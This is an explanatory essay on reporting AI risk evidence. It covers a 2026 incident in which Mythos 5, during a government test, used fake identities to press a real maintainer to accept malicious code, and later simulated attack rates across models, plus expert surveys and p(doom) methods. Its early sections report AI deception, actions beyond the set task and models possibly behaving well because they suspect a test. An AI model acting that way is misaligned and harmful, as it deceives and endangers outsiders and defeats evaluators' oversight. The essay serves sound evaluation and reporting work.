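| About 141,000 hacking-test records in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million records of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The second rate is less reassuring than it sounds because the wider search deliberately included many records of other kinds of work, where Claude may have had no way to reach an outside system. Someone deciding whether to give an agent internet access needs to know how likely misconduct is when the agent has the opportunity. Even the first rate is only a rough guide to that, because the search behind it missed some records with internet access, including the fourth case, which was found later.

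"No harm" also needs care. Anthropic says that the actions in July "impacted real people and organizations", and at the very least a stranger had to deal with a campaign of deception. The institute considered the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases, because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. The lack of damage is therefore partly evidence of the maintainer's alertness.

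### Do newer models do it less?

In October the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. No real person was involved.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
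| | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The problem appears to be solved in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 and getting worse in OpenAI's, but both trends are uncertain because the models may have noticed the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake. It might act differently if it believed the targets were real, so its 32% could be too high.

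XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares two explanations for the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, and the institute says it cannot rule out that the models recognized the test. An accurate summary would say that newer Claude models did this much less in simulations, for reasons nobody has yet established.

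The institute designed the scenarios to investigate attacks on outsiders, and began each one with a record of failed attempts to solve the challenge. So the 60% for Mythos 5 is not an estimate of how often the model makes such attacks in ordinary use.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident in simulation, with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 usually carried on, even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers think its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

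### What the headlines kept

Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, fits Mythos 5 much better than the other model, since Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, may make readers think of an escape, but the models used a connection that the institute gave them.

The October coverage was misleading in subtler ways. In the headline of *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), Tech Times UK also said that the model continued even when tests flagged the risk to real people. This conflates the July incident, which had a real target, with the later replays, which did not. "No mercy" also suggests cruelty, for which the investigators offered no evidence. The headline of Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) is ambiguous. The model did often disregard the prospect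 of harm, but many readers will take the headline to mean that harm occurred.

Other reporters described the conditions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentioned the internet access, the missing filters and the doubt about whether the model understood that its actions were real. The Record quoted the institute's request that people interpret the incident with "caution and nuance" and its admission that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

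The table gives three ways to report the worst of the July runs in one sentence.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Overstated | A rogue AI broke out of a government laboratory and attacked software developers. |
| Understated | An AI model with its safety filters off made some failed hacking attempts during a test, and nobody came to harm. |
| Accurate | In a British government test with internet access on and safety filters off, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake identities to press for approval, but a human reviewer refused it and investigators found no resulting harm. |

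The first sentence is false about the escape and leaves out that the attack failed. "Rogue" also implies that the model had turned against its operators, but according to the institute, it was pursuing the task they had set.

The second sentence contains nothing false, but a reader would picture an exercise confined to a simulation. They would be surprised to learn that the target was a stranger whom the model had tried to deceive, and that it took a careful human to stop it. Reassuring statements often mislead by leaving out the facts that would worry people.

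The third sentence is long because it gives the conditions, the behavior and the outcome. A writer shortening it could cut the model's name but should keep the real target and the missing filters, because omitting either would change the meaning. If there is room for another sentence, the best addition is that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, and that the institute cannot say how likely this is outside such tests.

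### A low risk on poor evidence

Overall verdicts are the hardest findings to report because they combine many tests and incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed, among other risks, the danger that the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. It divided the argument into eight claims and gave a likelihood for most of them, calling it "unlikely", for example, that the models had strong abilities they could use covertly. It rated the overall risk low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

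METR's researchers reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made three judgements that a hurried reader could easily merge:

- Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July.
- They thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.
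- They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A journalist could quote the first point under the headline that experts agree Claude is safe, or the third under the headline that experts condemn Anthropic's safety case. Each headline would have a basis in the review but would mislead without the other, because the review states both that the probability is low and that confidence in it is limited.

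The reason a risk is rated low determines how long the rating will hold. A car that can't go faster than walking pace is fairly safe even with bad brakes, but someone has to check the brakes before fitting a bigger engine. Similarly, if the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, a more capable model needs a new assessment, since the old rating gives little reassurance about it. If the risk were low because the alignment training worked, some of the reassurance might carry over.

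Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, and did neither. The internal version contained examples that the public one omitted, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

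A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more access to Anthropic's data and covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still low.

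## Using expert surveys and forecasts

Tests and incidents show what AI models do now, but they cannot give the probability of a catastrophe decades away. Writers who want that probability usually quote experts, and the estimate depends heavily on which experts they quote.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
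| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 29 AI experts in a forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 experts worried about AI | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
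| 9 superforecasters and 2 experts who doubted the danger | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The highest median is about 200 times the lowest, so a reader learns very little from "experts say". To quote such a number fairly, a writer has to say who answered and how the organisers found them, give the exact question, and show how widely the answers varied. If some of the group's earlier forecasts can now be checked, the writer should also report how they turned out.

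### Who answered

The 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The figure describes opinion in 2023, so a writer who quotes it should give the year. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, mentions a further round in 2024 in its *FAQ* but lists the results as still to come.

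Only about 15% of the people invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the median would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit on seeing the questions about extinction. The most convincing evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered.

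Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a different objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*: the six venues do not include the main conferences on AI ethics, and researchers who publish there might have answered differently. "AI researchers who publish at leading technical venues" describes the group more accurately than "AI experts".

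The 59 safety leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on preventing such disasters. People who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to make a career of reducing it, so we would expect this group's median to be high, and the organisers warned readers about this. The group has also thought about the question for longer than most people. Their figure is worth quoting as the view of people who work on the problem, but not of experts in general.

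An audience can be even less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard University. It reports that their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

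The tournament in the table is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long considered AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This comparison appears in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The difference between 3% and 0.38% may therefore reflect recruitment as well as expertise.

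*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. A headline presenting the 10% as AI's own forecast would be misleading, because models learn from what people have written, probably including reports of these same surveys. Their answers therefore do not add 241 independent opinions to those of the researchers.

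### What the question asked

Grace and colleagues used three versions of their question about extinction or disempowerment, and gave each respondent one of them at random.

| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

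Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all causes together, and the 2022 survey also found the first twice as high as the second. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the difference between 5% and 10% in a survey of this kind is too unreliable to support an argument.

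Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it asks about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The criticism is fair, because a median can combine answers from people thinking about engineered viruses and people thinking about a machine takeover. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it does not know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, though it has some evidence that the share is low.

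Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine able to outperform people at every task. The three versions in the table don't include that assumption, but a fourth question, about the long-run effects of such machines, does. Its median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%.

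The safety leaders estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but the question did not mention AI, so a respondent could include nuclear war. They also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not make the future bad. Reporting the result as "safety leaders see a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone" would therefore wrongly attribute the whole estimate to AI and count disempowerment as death.

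Wording affects the answers of technically trained people too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. For tasks, the forecast also depended on whether the survey supplied dates and asked for probabilities or supplied probabilities and asked for dates. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second.

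### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect among the public. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample examples of likely and unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

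The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. People asked for a percentage may think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while people shown a list with several very rare events may lean towards tiny numbers. Neither answer is good evidence of what the public believes, because most people have probably never formed a belief about extinction precise enough for a survey to measure.

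It is less clear whether the same happens with experts. Grace and colleagues accept that it might "at some scale", though they expect researchers' quantitative training to help. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who had thought hard about the subject, and had presumably met other examples of rare events, gave answers that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test would be better. The organisers of the next survey could run one without difficulty by giving a random half of the researchers the version with odds.

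### Three per cent named it as their main worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, published in March 2026, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked thousands of researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the 5% median.

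The two results are compatible because one is about how likely an outcome is and the other is about which worry comes first. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry, since damp and the mortgage trouble them every month, but many insure against it. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues' respondents show this pattern. When they rated eleven possible problems, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem.

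The 3% is also less striking beside the other answers, because the most common worry accounted for only about 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and some of those respondents may have feared a disaster that others would call existential.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The answers to their question support a narrower claim, that few researchers put extinction first. They do not show that the other 97% think extinction is impossible, and the 5% median does not show that researchers often worry about it. The team also objects that surveys of probabilities treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and divided they are. The second objection applies mainly to how people report such surveys, since a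 report can include the uncertainty and disagreement.

Researchers answered the 2026 survey in June and July 2024, so it does not describe opinion in 2026. The survey team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but AI Impacts' criticism of the survey gives 4%. The team invited 99,516 people. The 7.6% figure counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure matches the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed.

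### The spread behind the median

In January 2024, many headlines said that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, though few of the researchers may have thought exactly that. In the most widely used version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and some very high answers raised the mean to three times the median. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the probability at 10% or more. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

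A more accurate report of the 2023 result would say, "Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Their answers varied widely." This is longer than the headline, but it makes clear that the researchers disagree.

A list of single numbers also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Two experts may both say 5% when one thinks anything from 4% to 6% is reasonable and the other anything from 0.1% to 40%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the first forecasts from LEAP, the panel whose later estimates of catastrophe appeared above. Across all the questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for the rest.

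### A vote share reported as a probability

The same LEAP report contained a mistake that shows why writers should look up the original question. In November 2025 it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The 23% was actually the average expert's forecast of the share of LEAP's panellists who would, at the end of 2030, choose the survey's description of rapid progress, over its slow and moderate ones, as the best match for what had happened.

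The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and her chance of winning. A pollster who expects her to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Very different beliefs about AI can also lead to the same answer on LEAP's question. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not, so her average forecast of the vote is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another expert is certain that progress will not be rapid, but he also answers 24% because he expects that share of the panel to be easily impressed and choose "rapid" anyway.

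Readers pointed out the problem on an online forum, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. As with AGI, no measurement will settle which scenario came true, so the institute had a sensible reason for asking the unusual question. But the correction doesn't fix the data, because at least one respondent said he had misread the question, and others may have given the probability that the report originally described. Asking for the probability and the vote share separately would have avoided the confusion.

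### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what later happened.

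| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. These figures make both groups' forecasts look worse than they were, because multiplying assumes the outcomes were unrelated, and all four depended on the same advances in language models. The record is still evidence that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and that experts did so to a lesser degree.

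Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the results don't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The median expert predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

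Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to quote a group's median before one famous person's figure, provided the writer also describes the group.

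The Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-range risks, and found correlations close to zero. This gives little support to the common argument that we should trust superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk because they have a better record, or to the opposite argument that their mistakes about AI discredit them. Thirty-eight questions are a limited test, and a forecaster can be good at predicting next year's benchmark scores without knowing much about extinction. More of the questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

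### Why informed people still disagree

The tournament paid participants for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments, hurried notes and large, mostly anonymous teams.

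The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project, the adversarial collaboration in the last two rows of the first table. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read material, discussed it and joined video calls. The institute had recruited them because they disagreed, and the concerned experts came through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore doesn't measure how divided experts are in general, but the project lets us look closely at what divides people who have heard the other side's case.

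The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments was not the main reason they disagreed. Yet the concerned group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their estimates.

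The two groups also didn't differ much about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This limits what we can learn about extinction risk from the missed benchmark forecasts. A sceptic who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected may simply expect powerful AI sooner, without thinking extinction more likely.

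The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups disagreed mainly about what would follow:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first of these greatly affects the dates. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Many sceptics also regarded their own estimates of existential catastrophe as worryingly high. Citing 0.12% as proof that superforecasters dismiss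 the danger would therefore misrepresent them.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while years of AI progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Questions on popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, mattered even less.

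Some of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what this last difference means. One suggested that the concerned group has to rely on a theory because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting skill counts against it. Both points have some merit, but the second assumes that skill at short-range questions carries over to this question, and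 the tournament produced no evidence that it does.

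## Deciding whether to give a single number

When careful people's estimates differ by a factor of 200, a writer may wonder whether to print any. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, advise governments to give such figures no weight. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise and don't mind if companies use them. Their objection is as much political as statistical. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it limits what they may do, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

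### No record, no theory, no way to check

A forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, by calculating from a theory, or by pointing to a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk by counting past accidents because they have data on many similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested counting extinctions of other animals, economic upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

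Even a long record of past events may not support an estimate for an event far larger than any in it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The curve fits attacks across a thousandfold range of deaths and would have to hold across a further ten-millionfold range. A very slight bend in it could make the estimated chance a thousand times smaller.

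Astronomers can use theory and data from thousands of small impacts to infer how often large asteroids strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They use two imaginary forecasters to show why a good track record isn't enough to justify trusting it. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. G's record would still look almost perfect. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better average Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm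 of the probability given to what happened.

Their conclusion that nobody could detect such exaggeration goes too far. F and G answer different questions in this example. If they answered the same ones, about 110,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score, and far fewer with a simple count. Suppose G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. We can therefore test forecasters on rare events by asking about many of them, though we can't test whether that skill carries over to extinction.

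Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom.

### What the replies establish

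Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much anyone knows. If we know a coin is biased but have no idea which way, its chance of landing heads is 50%, the same as a fair coin's. Anyone who wants to know the evidence behind a number can ask for it.

Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. This is less convincing, because the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If each possibility is given equal probability, extinction gets a half when the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", but a third when it is "extinction", "permanent loss of control" and "neither". Alexander doesn't need to get a number from ignorance alone, since he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

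Modesty can also produce a bad number. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. When people make such a judgement but refuse to give a number, nobody else can examine it properly.

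Numbers make inconsistent estimates easier to spot, as one of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally. A sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

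Numbers also make forecasters accountable. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Al Jazeera published an article on 9 February saying Russia would not invade, but by 11 February the Metaculus forecast was 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. This supports using numbers for events without close precedents, though a forecast of extinction by 2100 won't be settled within weeks, as this one was.

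A reader commenting under the original essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot know that restrictions are unnecessary. Their point about the burden of proof is a good reason to demand a stronger justification from someone who proposes a ban than from someone who proposes a study. But it doesn't help an official judge whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. They also say that if any of the tournament's figures deserve weight, it is the superforecasters' lower ones. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' short-term forecasts were no more accurate than the experts' overall, and less accurate on AI.

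The essay supports a narrower claim than its title makes, but still an important one. A bare p(doom) cannot justify a costly policy, and averaging a thousand of them does not supply the missing reasons. The objection is much weaker for estimates of individual steps towards harm, which can draw on trials and incident records. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects.

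Their criticism applies especially well to very precise figures. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* explains that most of the increase came from a change in the forecaster's model, and only a modest part from new evidence about AI. The old model had lowered the estimate by more than a factor of ten. If one modelling choice can change the estimate that much, the two decimal places are meaningless and even the first digit is doubtful.

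### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the numbers but asking for more of them. Lohn distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation, such as which side of a die lands face up. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how things work, such as what is printed on the die's sides. Further study reduces only the epistemic kind. Lohn argues that probability works well for chance but poorly for ignorance, and that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

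If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you could give at least three sensible answers when asked the chance of rolling a star.

| Measure | What it asks | How to work it out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How much of the evidence supports a star? | One side of the six definitely has a star | 1/6 (17%) |
| Plausibility | How much does the evidence leave open? | Four sides have a star or might have one | 4/6 (67%) |
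| Probability | How likely is a star? | One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so assume the rest are similar | 1/3 (33%) |

Belief and Plausibility are capitalized here because they are technical terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. The gap between them is the share of the die's sides you know nothing about. If you saw the three hidden sides, the gap would be zero and all three measures would give the same number.

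Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and

probability = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
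|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An adviser with either triplet would report a p(doom) of 25%. The first adviser claims to understand the danger as well as a casino understands roulette. More research would not change the figure, so a policymaker might as well decide now. The second adviser admits to knowing almost nothing, and reports 25% only because the little evidence available runs three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker who hears this should expect the figure to change a great deal and ask what research would help.

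Lohn also shows that people can disagree about the probability of catastrophe while agreeing about the evidence for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] give those probabilities, and both have a Belief of 0.05%. On these figures, the two groups would differ only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks their reported arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

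The formula for probability assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part, which is reasonable for a die but doubtful when the known part is 0.4% of the whole. Splitting the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead give 42% for the die and about 50% for the second adviser. The formula also gives a probability of 100% when there is slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.01, 0, 0.99]. The triplet is therefore more informative than any single probability calculated from it.

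### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent pure ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. If they represent confidence that there won't be one, the experts partly contradict each other, and the amount of conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.29.

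Two common rules handle this conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. When they have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. For two experts, this means multiplying their figures for each part of the triplet, taking the square root of each product, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

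| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can thus produce a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. An analyst who has only the experts' probabilities cannot tell which result is right without asking them again. Dempster's rule can also give a result below both experts' figures, because it treats them as two separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. Most people who estimate AI risk have read much the same arguments, so logarithmic pooling will usually suit their estimates better.

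Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results. In the best-known example, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

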